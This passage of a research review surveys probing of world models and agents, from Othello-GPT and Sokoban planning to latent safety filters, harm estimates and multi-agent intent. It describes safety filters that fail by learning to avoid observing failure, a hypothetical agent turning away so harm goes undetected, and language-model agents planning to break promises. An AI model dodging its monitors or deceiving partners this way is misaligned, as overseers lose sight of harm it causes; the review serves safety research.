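The team then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. On a network trained on randomly generated games, linear probes got just over 20% of squares wrong even in the best layer, while nonlinear probes with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained copy of the network, the nonlinear probes got about 26% wrong, so the probes could not have worked out the board by themselves. Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT encodes the board nonlinearly.

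Later that year, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg relabeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the other player ("theirs"). With these labels, the error of the linear probes fell below 1%. The network had encoded the board linearly, relative to the player whose turn it was.

The reason is easy to see in numbers. For an occupied square, let $m = 1$ if the disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it does not. Let $t = 1$ if Black is about to move and $-1$ if White is. Then the disc's colour, with black as $1$ and white as $-1$, is

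$$c = m\,t .$$

A linear probe can't recover the product of $m$ and $t$ from separate directions for each, because the effect of one depends on the value of the other. An MLP can compute the product, but a linear probe for $m$ doesn't need it. Othello's rules also favour encoding $m$, because a legal move has to trap some of the other player's discs, whichever colour those are.

Othello-GPT had to learn this relative view, but designers build it into other game networks. The inputs to AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, a similar open-source engine, always present the board from the side of the player about to move.

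Labels for ownership could have the same problem. Suppose one network controls both A and B, as often happens in self-play, and takes each agent's view in turn. A linear probe for "B planted this tree" might fail even though a probe for "I planted this tree" succeeds. With three or more agents, a probe might detect "someone else's tree" even if the latent state does not distinguish B's trees from C's. Researchers should therefore try several versions of a label before concluding that a feature is missing.

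The Othello result is relevant to ownership too, because the model has to infer whose disc occupies each square from the whole history of moves. But Othello-GPT, unlike an RSSM, can attend to every earlier move at once. Its training task rewards keeping track of every disc, since almost all of them affect which moves are legal, whereas who planted a tree might not affect anything a world model is trained to predict. A disc that is "mine" also gives its player no right that others ought to respect.

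### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. It cannot pull them, so a wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced an agent called DRC, which plays the game well without an explicit world model. DRC has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each action. It solves more levels when it has extra time to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning internally.

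Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plans themselves. They trained probes to predict two facts about each square of the grid:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

The label function can compute these facts only after the episode ends, because they depend on the agent's later actions. The smallest probes had 160 weights each and took only the 32 activations at the square in question as input. They did far better than probes on the raw observation, and adding the activations at neighbouring squares improved them only slightly. The agent therefore stores this information in the activations at the square it concerns.

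Together, the decoded directions form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the agent starts with a short route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate over the 15 extra rounds of computation.

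The team also changed the plans. In specially designed levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's own weight vectors to the latent state,

$$g' = g + w_k ,$$

where $g$ is the activations at one square and $w_k$ is the vector for the desired prediction, such as "never" for squares on the short route. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added vectors of similar length from untrained probes:

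| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors provide the comparison that the Atari experiment on IRIS lacked. They sometimes worked, and their success varied widely from vector to vector, but the trained vectors did better in every layer. Success also required the agent to follow the route the researchers had chosen, not just to change its output.

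In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network's latent state has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these store the plan directly. For example, a high value for a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

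The network starts building routes by activating the squares next to boxes and targets. Fixed patterns of weights then extend each route one square at a time, mostly in a straight line, with weaker connections for turns. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete for the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. These weights amount to part of a transition model, although nobody trained the agent to predict its environment.

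To check their interpretation, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what selected channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. They also compared how well their channels and linear probes could be used to change the agent's next action. The channels were only slightly more effective for boxes (86.3% against 82.5%) but much more effective for the agent's own movements (53.2% against 20.7%). Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore predict well without reliably identifying the channels the agent uses.

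In an orchard, a similar probe might show which trees the agent will pick from before it gets there. Combined with a separate record of who owns each tree, this would give advance warning of theft. The probe would detect only a plan to pick apples, which is a stand-in for theft, and the agent could have such a plan without representing the owner.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero normally combines a network with a tree search, like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead by itself when the search is removed. The network is a 15-layer transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. The team used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, Leela makes the first and third moves, and the opponent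 makes the second.

Their main method was activation patching. They changed one detail of the board, such as the location of a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the resulting vector for a single square into a run on the original position. If this lowered the probability that the network assigned to the correct first move, that square's vector must have contained information the network used to choose the move. In layer 10, replacing the vector for the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the destination of the first move, no other square's replacement lowered them by more than 0.55.

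The team also trained a probe to predict the square where the third move ends. It gives each candidate square $y$ the score

$$(U h_y)\cdot(V h_{1}) + c ,$$

where $h_y$ is the vector for that square, $h_1$ is the vector for the square where the first move ends, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned. The probe compares two vectors instead of taking a weighted sum of one, so it is more powerful than a linear probe. It was right in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of Leela. The puzzles all had a single best line that Leela had found, so accuracy in ordinary positions could be lower.

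*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only somewhat better than probes on an untrained network. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela favour the first move of the other, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines.

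The results were different for the opponent's replies. Probes could predict the squares involved, but patching showed no significant direct role for those squares in Leela's choice. Leela may use this information indirectly, in a way patching does not capture, or may not use it. Cruz also leaves open whether the network is planning or has learned very sophisticated pattern matching.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, later found that Leela can compute the right move and still play a different one. They applied the network's output head to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer ranked highest. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved under the same selection rules. Nearly half of the forgotten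 puzzles end in checkmate.

The look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. Probes predicted the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, and patching showed a similar pattern in both. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. The correct move usually involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play.

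To test this, they shifted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The intervention also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than recover answers the network had already found. Chess puzzles tend to reward aggressive moves, so part of the gain may come from making Leela more aggressive. The forgotten puzzles are still good evidence that a network can contain a readable, correct answer and still output a different one. In the same way, a probe might correctly decode that B will go hungry while the agent takes the apples anyway.

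### Features that help the agent win

Nearly all the features in these studies help with the task the network was trained on. Threats matter in chess, connections matter in Hex, and where the boxes will go matters in Sokoban. Othello-GPT isn't trying to win, but it needs the state of the board to predict legal moves. A bystander's welfare may be useless for an agent's task. If so, these successes are a poor guide to whether a probe could find it.

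Chess and Hex might seem to provide evidence about other agents, since each has an opponent. But in both games one player's gain is the other's loss. If the expected result for A is $v_A$, the expected result for the opponent is

$$v_B = -v_A .$$

When one player's gain is the other's loss, a network that predicts its own chances also predicts its opponent's. A probe for "the opponent is worse off" could therefore succeed by reading the agent's own prospects with the sign reversed. That wouldn't work in the orchard, where B can lose apples without any change in A's future rewards. Multi-player social games, in which agents can do well or badly together, are better for testing such a probe.

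Hex offers weak evidence about features that do not matter for winning. A dead cell is an empty cell that can't affect the outcome, whoever fills it. Lovering and colleagues found that their probes detected dead cells less well than most other concepts. At the end of training, the agent still played in dead cells in 25% of the relevant tests. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have had little reason to avoid such moves, because a wasted move often does no harm. But dead cells are also hard to identify in general, which could explain the result equally well.

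A variant of Sokoban could separate these explanations. Suppose an easily visible mark shows which boxes contain a bystander's eggs, which break if the agent pushes the box. The mark doesn't affect the reward or how the box moves. A probe for "the agent will push this box" would probably succeed, as it did for Bush and colleagues. A probe for "the agent will break eggs" would succeed only if the latent state also retained the mark, and it should be tested on pairs of levels that differ only in which boxes are marked.

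## Can danger and harm be read from a world model?

Roboticists already train classifiers on the latent states of world models to flag danger, such as a bag of sweets about to spill. These classifiers are similar to a probe for harm, and robots act on their output, so a classifier's mistakes have visible results. But the labels mark events that a designer wants the robot to avoid, which are at best proxies for harm to someone else.

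### How a latent safety filter works

A latent safety filter overrides a robot's ordinary policy when a proposed action would make a failure unavoidable. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter from a world model, a failure classifier, a safety value and a fallback policy.

The world model learns from recordings that include some failures. A small network, the failure classifier $\ell$, then learns from labelled images to give safe latent states positive scores and failed ones negative scores. It minimises

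$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\{0,\ \delta - \ell(s)\} + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{failed}} \max\{0,\ \delta + \ell(s)\},$$

where $s$ is the latent state. The margin $\delta$ stops the classifier from scoring everything as zero.

This classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. To anticipate them, the team trains another network on imagined rollouts to estimate the safety value

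$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]\Big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. The minimum carries a future failure back to the present, so $V(s)$ is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action eventually leads to failure. The fallback policy picks the action with the highest predicted safety value. When the robot is running, the filter predicts the state after the proposed action and lets the action through if its safety value exceeds a small threshold. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over.

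In a simulated test, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded failure, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip. The classifier flagged only step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share with a fallen block from 36% to 20%.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested a real arm that picked up an open bag of Skittles. Under a policy that had learned a bad grasp, the arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. The filter still worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. They suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the dynamics model could not predict how the bags would move.

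A gap in the training data can also make the filter too pessimistic. When the team trained a world model on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter treated a collision as unavoidable if turning right was the only way to avoid it. Similarly, a model trained on an agent that never leaves apples on the tree might treat B's loss as unavoidable.

Only the Skittles classifier resembles a probe, because the team trained it after the world model. In the simulations, the team trained the classifier and world model together, so the labels may have shaped the latent states.

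*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the fixed classifier with a measure of similarity to an image that the user supplies while the robot is running. The raw latent vectors did not match people's sense of similarity well enough, so the team trained an extra network to adjust them. A user could in principle supply a picture of B's empty basket, but the filter would then avoid every state that looked like it, including one in which B had eaten the apples.

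### Cost predictors and shields

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) uses safety labels to train the world model itself. It adds a head to DreamerV3's RSSM that predicts a cost $c_t$, a penalty separate from the reward, and adds the head's error, $-\ln p(c_t \mid h_t, z_t)$, to the world model's training loss.

One version of SafeDreamer plans at decision time. It samples 500 sequences of 15 actions in the world model and scales each sequence's predicted cost up to a whole episode. If enough sequences stay under a cost limit, it selects those with the highest reward, and if too few do, it selects those with the lowest cost. It then samples new sequences around the selected ones and repeats the process six times. Another version trains the actor on imagined rollouts, with a penalty for cost that grows while the cost exceeds the limit, and doesn't plan at decision time.

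For tasks with camera images, Huang and colleagues set the cost limit at 2 per episode. A limit of zero would have blocked nearly every plan, because the cost head predicts a small positive cost even in a completely safe state. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 2 allows an average predicted cost of only 0.002 per step, so small errors in the cost head can change which plans are accepted.

Across five navigation tasks with camera images, the version that trains the actor earned about as much reward as an earlier method, LAMBDA, with 94.3% less cost. Without the image reconstruction loss, training failed to reduce cost in one task, apparently because the cost labels alone didn't make the latent state good enough. Giving unsafe steps more weight in the loss seemed to help, probably because they are rare.

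Some of these costs are for events that are closer to harming others than spilling sweets is. The agent incurs a cost for touching or moving fragile vases, and for touching "gremlins", which are objects that move around by themselves. Neither has interests, so both are only stand-ins for a victim. Huang and colleagues also combine all the costs into one number, so a predicted cost of 1 could mean that the agent will hit a gremlin or that it will enter a hazardous area.

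*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced an earlier method called latent shielding, which trains a classifier for rule violations as part of an RSSM. Before each action, the shield samples 10 or 20 imagined futures and rejects the action if too many contain a violation. It then checks other actions and takes the first that seems safe, or a random action if none does.

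In a fixed grid world with forbidden squares, the latent shield reduced violations from 2.25 to 0.30 per 500-step episode, although it checked only two steps ahead. A shield that used the true simulator had no violations. Older shields could be proved safe relative to a hand-written model of the environment, but a shield that uses a learned model lacks this guarantee. The agent with the latent shield broke the rule about 1,260 times during training, because the classifier needed examples of violations. A classifier for harm would likewise need recorded or simulated harm.

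### Hot wax and an opaque bottle

All these methods assume that the latent state contains the information the classifier needs. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this assumption on a real robot arm, using two tasks in which an ordinary camera does not capture the decisive fact.

The wax task involves what Kim and colleagues call an estimation gap, where the observations do not show whether a failure is happening now. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72 °C. An infrared camera supplies the labels. Kim and colleagues trained one RSSM on colour images and another on colour and infrared images, then built a latent safety filter on each. The ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it. The filter with infrared images lifted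 the pan in time in all 20 trials, while the filter with colour images alone failed in 17 of 20.

The camera-only filter tended to take over earlier than the infrared filter, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. When Kim and colleagues gave the camera-only model the actions from a recorded lift, it wrongly predicted that the wax would overheat, so it had apparently not learned that lifting the pan helps.

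The rice task has a prediction gap, where the model can recognise a failure once it happens but cannot reliably predict it. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice, and it fails if more than five grains visibly spill. A touch sensor on the gripper gives information about whether the bottle is full. Kim and colleagues trained transformer world models on 650 recordings, with and without touch, and then let the arm pour from a full bottle 50 times without intervening. For more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, the camera-only model had predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

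An ordinary test on recorded data barely revealed the problem. Over 16-step rollouts, the camera-only rice model had an F1 score of 0.988 and the model with touch had 0.991. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. On the cases where the two models disagreed, the camera-only model scored 0 and the model with touch scored 0.738. Most moments in a recording are easy to classify, so the few that come just before a spill have little effect on the overall score.

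### How 87% accuracy can contain little information

For estimation gaps, Kim and colleagues propose measuring the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$,

$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

where the entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about the label and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observation is known. Calculating the second term requires the true probability of danger given each image, which nobody knows. Kim and colleagues therefore use the probabilities $Q$ that a linear probe predicts:

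$$I(Y;X) \;\geq\; H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln Q(Y \mid X)\big].$$

The last term is the probe's average log loss. It equals $H(Y \mid X)$ plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, which is never negative, so the formula gives a lower bound. Dividing by $H(Y)$ scales the result so that 0 means the probe extracted no information about $Y$ and 1 means it extracted all of it.

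Suppose 10% of images show danger, so the label's entropy is 0.325 nats. A probe that gives every image a 10% chance of danger is 90% accurate if we count its answer as "safe", but its log loss is also 0.325, so its information score is 0. A probe with a log loss of 0.253 would score 0.22.

The results for the two tasks were:

| Task and input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Normalised mutual information |
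|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.870 | 0.626 | 0.221 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.801 |
| Wax, both | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.853 |
| Rice, colour | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Rice, touch | 0.838 | 0.687 | 0.221 |
| Rice, both | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.968 |

The accuracy of 0.870 for wax and colour images overstates how well the probe did. Accuracy that high is possible with a balanced accuracy of 0.626 only if the more common label covers at least about 83% of the test images, so a probe that did not use the images and always gave that label would have been about 83% accurate or better.

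Kim and colleagues point out that mutual information separates colour from infrared images more sharply than either kind of accuracy. For balanced accuracy, this is partly because chance scores 0.5 rather than 0. If we rescale it so that chance is 0, the scores become 0.25 for colour and 0.97 for infrared, which are at least as far apart as the mutual information scores of 0.221 and 0.801. A different advantage of mutual information is that it penalises a probe for being confident and wrong.

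The score of 0.221 is a lower bound on the information in the world model, and a nonlinear probe might find more. The probe also reads the encoder's output for the camera image, not the RSSM's memory, which could in principle track how long the pan has been on the hotplate. For the rice task, the colour images score 0.962 because they clearly show a spill that has already happened, so a high score for the current label does not rule out a prediction gap.

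### A filter that avoids seeing the failure

Kim and colleagues also simulated a vehicle on a hot surface. An infrared image shows the vehicle's temperature, but a colour image shows burn marks only after the vehicle has left the surface. The filter that used infrared images moved the vehicle off the surface before it overheated. The filter that used only colour images stopped the vehicle on the surface, where the burn marks never became visible, because its policy had learned to avoid visible burn marks rather than overheating.

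A filter for harm could fail in the same way. If its world model receives only the images from agent A's camera, A might face away from B's basket so that the model doesn't predict an image of it empty. The filter would then report no harm, even though B had lost the apples. To detect this failure, a researcher would have to take the labels from the simulator's records and include cases where B is out of view.

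### Better training or more caution

To address the estimation gap, Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct both colour and infrared ones. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. But its encoder's information score was about 0.15, lower than the 0.221 of the model whose filter usually failed, so the score did not predict whether the filter would work.

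The infrared training probably taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, though the model still could not estimate the wax's temperature. This filter intervened earlier than the one with an infrared camera, and at more varied temperatures. Extra training signals do not always help this much. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, adding hazard labels to the world model's loss changed little.

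A researcher could similarly use the simulator's records to train A's world model to predict what is in B's basket, even when A cannot see it. The model might learn which of A's acts usually leave B with fewer apples, without being able to predict how many B has now.

To address the prediction gap, the team adjusted the threshold at which the filter steps in, without changing the model. For each of the 50 recorded spills, they found the highest failure probability that the model had predicted beforehand. They set the threshold so that about 12% of these probabilities fell below it, with a small correction for sample size. This method, called conformal calibration, limits the expected share of missed spills to 12%, provided that future spills resemble the recorded ones.

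The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch but only 0.02 for the camera-only model, which had given some spills almost no chance of happening. In new trials with a full bottle, each filter let 7 of 50 pours go ahead and spill. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed 60% of pours and the camera-only filter allowed 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the other one, but also made it block most harmless pours. In the orchard, a filter that couldn't tell who owned each tree would likewise have to stop A from picking most of A's own apples.

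### From the robot's failure to another agent's loss

The labels in these experiments mark failures in the robot's own task, such as burnt wax or a fallen block. A spill could also harm somebody, but no label records what happened to a victim or how that differs from what would have happened otherwise.

A failure classifier trained to flag states in which B has fewer than six apples at the end of day 4 would flag B's five apples after A's theft. It would also flag five apples if B had been ill and had picked fewer, and it would miss the theft if B had started with 20 apples.

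The safety value comes closer to measuring harm because it compares actions. If $V$ is positive before A's act and negative afterwards, A could have avoided the failure and the act made it unavoidable. But the safety value compares the act with the best A could have done, not with a chosen default such as the share that local custom allows. It also depends on whether B falls below six apples, not on how many B loses.

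### Computing harm from two rollouts

To estimate harm from two imagined rollouts, one with A's act $a$ and one with the default $\bar a$, a researcher needs a probe $\hat u$ that reads B's total harvest from a latent state. Over $N$ pairs of rollouts, each $k$ steps long, the estimate is

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\Big\{0,\ \hat u\big(s^{\bar a,i}_{t+k}\big) - \hat u\big(s^{a,i}_{t+k}\big)\Big\}.$$

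With rollouts from the third morning to the end of day 4, a perfect model and probe would recover the harm of three apples. The default has to cover the whole period, because if the researcher replaced only A's first action and then returned to A's usual policy, A would probably take the apples a moment later in the default rollout too.

A model can predict the frequencies of outcomes perfectly and still get the harm wrong, because those frequencies do not determine harm. Suppose B ends up with either four or eight apples, with equal probability, whatever A does. The expected harm is zero if B's luck would have been the same under both actions, one if the outcomes are independent, and two if B's luck would always have been reversed. A world model learns from runs that each show the outcome of only one action, so its training data would be the same in all three cases. Using the same random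 draws in the rollouts for both actions gives a single answer, which may be wrong.

Errors in the rollouts can also change the result, even if the probe is perfect. Suppose the model has learned that the patch grows two apples every night, but not that regrowth stops below a threshold. After the theft, it predicts that B will pick two more apples on day 4, for a total of seven. The calculated harm is then one apple instead of three.

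Random errors raise the estimated harm of a harmless act, because the formula turns negative differences into zero but keeps positive ones. If each predicted harvest has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one apple, the estimated harm averages 0.56 apples when the true harm is zero. Errors that are similar in both rollouts partly cancel, so a correlation of 0.9 between them reduces this average to 0.18 apples.

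Rollout errors can be hard to detect from inside the model. A common warning sign is disagreement among several networks trained to make the same prediction. Cao and Bansal (*When World Models Lie*, 2026) tested this with a simulated car whose world model had no training data from a slippery area that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. The networks' predictions still agreed until the car crashed.

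Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one it infers from the next observation. They use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and take the lowest safety value within that radius. In the slippery area, the errors grew, the safety value fell, and the filter steered the car away in time.

The same correction would work for only one of the two rollouts in the orchard. After A takes the apples, new observations show how wrong the model's prediction was. If A never follows the default, no observation can correct the model's prediction for the default. During testing, though, a researcher can check both predictions in the simulator.

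*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* describes a similar test for a driving simulator. For each recorded situation, its benchmark checks whether the other routes and speeds available to the planner would have been safe. Some models reached a very low validation loss but still classified many dangerous alternatives as safe. The benchmark does not calculate how much a victim loses. A version for harm would record B's harvest after each alternative and compare the true differences in harvest with those the probe reads from the imagined rollouts.

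## Can depletion, other agents' aims and ownership be read?

The closest thing to a test for depletion is a study of two Dreamer agents that share a patch of apples, but the researchers inspected the latent states by eye and did not train a probe. Others have trained probes for partners' and opponents' aims, mostly in agents without a world model. Existing work on ownership uses systems whose designers built in owners or territories from the start.

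### Two Dreamer agents and one apple patch

In *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) built a small, harsh version of Commons Harvest. Two agents share one patch, see only the area around themselves, and earn a reward for each apple they eat. Apples regrow more slowly than in earlier versions, and an empty patch never recovers. Each agent can also fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from the game.

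The team trained the agents independently with DreamerV2, whose world model is an RSSM. For comparison, they trained pairs with PPO and with R2D2, a model-free agent with recurrent memory. After 2,000 episodes, the DreamerV2 pairs had the highest average reward per agent, while the model-free pairs kept emptying the patch. In the team's videos, the DreamerV2 agents wait when only one apple is left.

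Ríos and colleagues credit the world models. But Dreamer agents usually need less experience than model-free ones, so PPO and R2D2 might have learned to wait with more training. The average reward also doesn't show how the agents divided the apples. An average of 10 could mean that each agent ate 10 apples, or that one ate 20 and the other none.

A patch can survive without any agent showing restraint. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier findings on Harvest, in which agents first destroyed the apple fields and later learned to remove one another with the beam. The fields then lasted because fewer agents were left to pick.

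Ríos and colleagues also turned imagined rollouts into pictures. Rollouts that began with many apples ended with many, and those that began with few ended with few. The other agent often appeared as a blur over several squares, which the team interprets as uncertainty about its next move. In some rollouts, the agent fired its beam at the other agent. The team takes this as proof that the model understands the benefit of having fewer competitors. A simpler explanation is that the actor had learned to fire and the rollout showed the result. Neither explanation requires the model to represent what the other agent loses.

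The pictures also don't show the most important test for depletion, which is to start one rollout with a single apple in the patch and another with none, and check whether only the first patch recovers.

### What a map of latent states leaves out

To examine the latent states themselves, the team used t-SNE, a method that arranges long vectors on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. It first gives each pair of states a probability $p_{ij}$ of being neighbours, which falls as the distance between them grows. It then moves the points $y_i$ around the map to minimise

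$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the corresponding probability on the map. Ríos and colleagues coloured each point by the estimated value of its state. States with similar values lay together, and the images behind some of the points suggested that the groups also shared a similar density of apples and the presence or absence of the other agent. One low-value group consisted of encounters between the two agents.

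The map suggests that apples and encounters affect the latent state, but it can't be tested the way a probe can, by checking its predictions for each state in unseen episodes. The reader decides afterwards what the states in a group have in common, and here there are several candidates. States with few apples also have lower expected reward and fewer apple-coloured pixels. A map of the raw images might have shown much the same groups, but the team did not make one for comparison.

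A map can also hide a feature that a linear probe would read perfectly. Suppose 100 latent coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and one more coordinate is 1 if the patch has collapsed and 0 if it hasn't. The 100 coordinates contribute 200 on average to the squared distance between two states, give or take about 28. If one patch has collapsed and the other hasn't, that adds only 1. Collapsed and healthy patches would be mixed on the map, although a linear probe could separate them with a single weight.

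*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) supports a similar map with a classifier test. Language-model agents with a deceptive persona promised to cooperate. In most rounds they planned to break the promise, but in some they meant to keep it and the game randomly reversed their move. The two kinds of round occupied separate regions of a map of the activations. A classifier trained on the activations separated them in held-out games with an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) A classifier that used only the prompt fields scored 0.76, one that used only the message text scored 0.65, and shuffling the labels gave 0.39.

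Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were accidental betrayals, so the perfect score depends on very few cases. An intention to deceive is morally relevant, but here the intention is the agent's own, and the network is a language model, not a world model.

Later work on world models with several agents has mostly built in a place for information about others. The DreamerV3-based model in *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) has a separate latent representation for each of two players, who cooperate and face no social dilemma. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, trained a model for a planner that sets taxes or chooses where to put public facilities. One module has the job of inferring each agent's hidden traits, such as skill, from its behaviour. Leroy-Stone (2026), in *Dreaming of Others*,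 proposes splitting the sampled part of an RSSM in two,

$$z_t = [z_t^{\text{env}},\ z_t^{\text{team}}],$$

and training the second part to predict a teammate's next action, but reports no experiments. None of these designs can show what an ordinary RSSM learns about other agents without such help.

### Which landmark will a partner choose?

In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), an early experiment on other agents' aims, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues trained three agents to cover three landmarks. The agents lose reward when they collide or when a landmark has no agent near it. They have no world model or memory. At each step, a network with two hidden layers of 128 units receives 14 numbers, which give the agent's own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

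The team recorded 4,000 episodes and set aside a quarter for testing. For each of the 25 time steps, they trained a linear probe to predict which landmark each agent would cover at the end. Probes on the first hidden layer predicted the partners' landmarks correctly in 50% to 70% of cases, compared with 33% by chance. Probes on the raw observation and on the second hidden layer did worse, and probes on the agent's action were close to chance. The first hidden layer had made the information in the observation easier to decode with a linear probe.

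*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern across layers in a transformer trained on recordings of goal-directed behaviour. The accuracy of linear probes for the current subgoal rose from 30% to about 50% halfway through the network. Once the transformer had been trained for a long time, accuracy was lower near the output than in the middle layers.

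Some of the accuracy in the landmark task may come from the agent's own plan. If the three agents always ended on different landmarks, a probe that detected only its own agent's destination could rule out that landmark and pick at random between the other two. It would be right half the time without any information about the partners' aims. Matiisen and colleagues report no control for this. One control would be to test the probe only on episodes that all end with the agent on the same landmark.

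The scores of 50% to 70% come from a version of training that shuffled the order of the agents in every episode, which removed another source of misleading scores. With the standard training method, each agent came to favour one landmark, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. In one run, agent 3 took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks.

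The agents with favourites also coped badly with unfamiliar partners. The team put one trained agent with two scripted agents that went straight to fixed landmarks, which left one landmark free. In the same run, the three agents then covered all the landmarks in these shares of episodes:

| Free landmark | With agent 1 | With agent 2 | With agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark 1 | 65% | 28% | 5% |
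| Landmark 2 | 42% | 75% | 2% |
| Landmark 3 | 3% | 2% | 78% |

Three trained agents together succeeded 48% of the time. An agent nearly always failed when only its least favourite landmark was free, even though its partners' aims were very obvious. Shuffling raised the success rate with scripted partners to the rate with trained ones, but training each agent with a wider range of partners didn't. The table reports the agents' behaviour, and the team did not test whether the probes stayed accurate with scripted partners. A probe for B's aims could have the same weakness if its training data contained only neighbours who had learned alongside A.

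### Partners in memory

An agent with a memory can work out a partner's aim by watching. Calvin Cao's blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026) describes a small personal study that adapts the Sokoban experiments of Bush and colleagues to two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a 9 by 7 grid, and each goes through one of three corridors to reach its goal. They get a penalty if they collide, and neither can see the other's goal. Both are model-free and use a version of DRC, the recurrent network from the Sokoban experiments.

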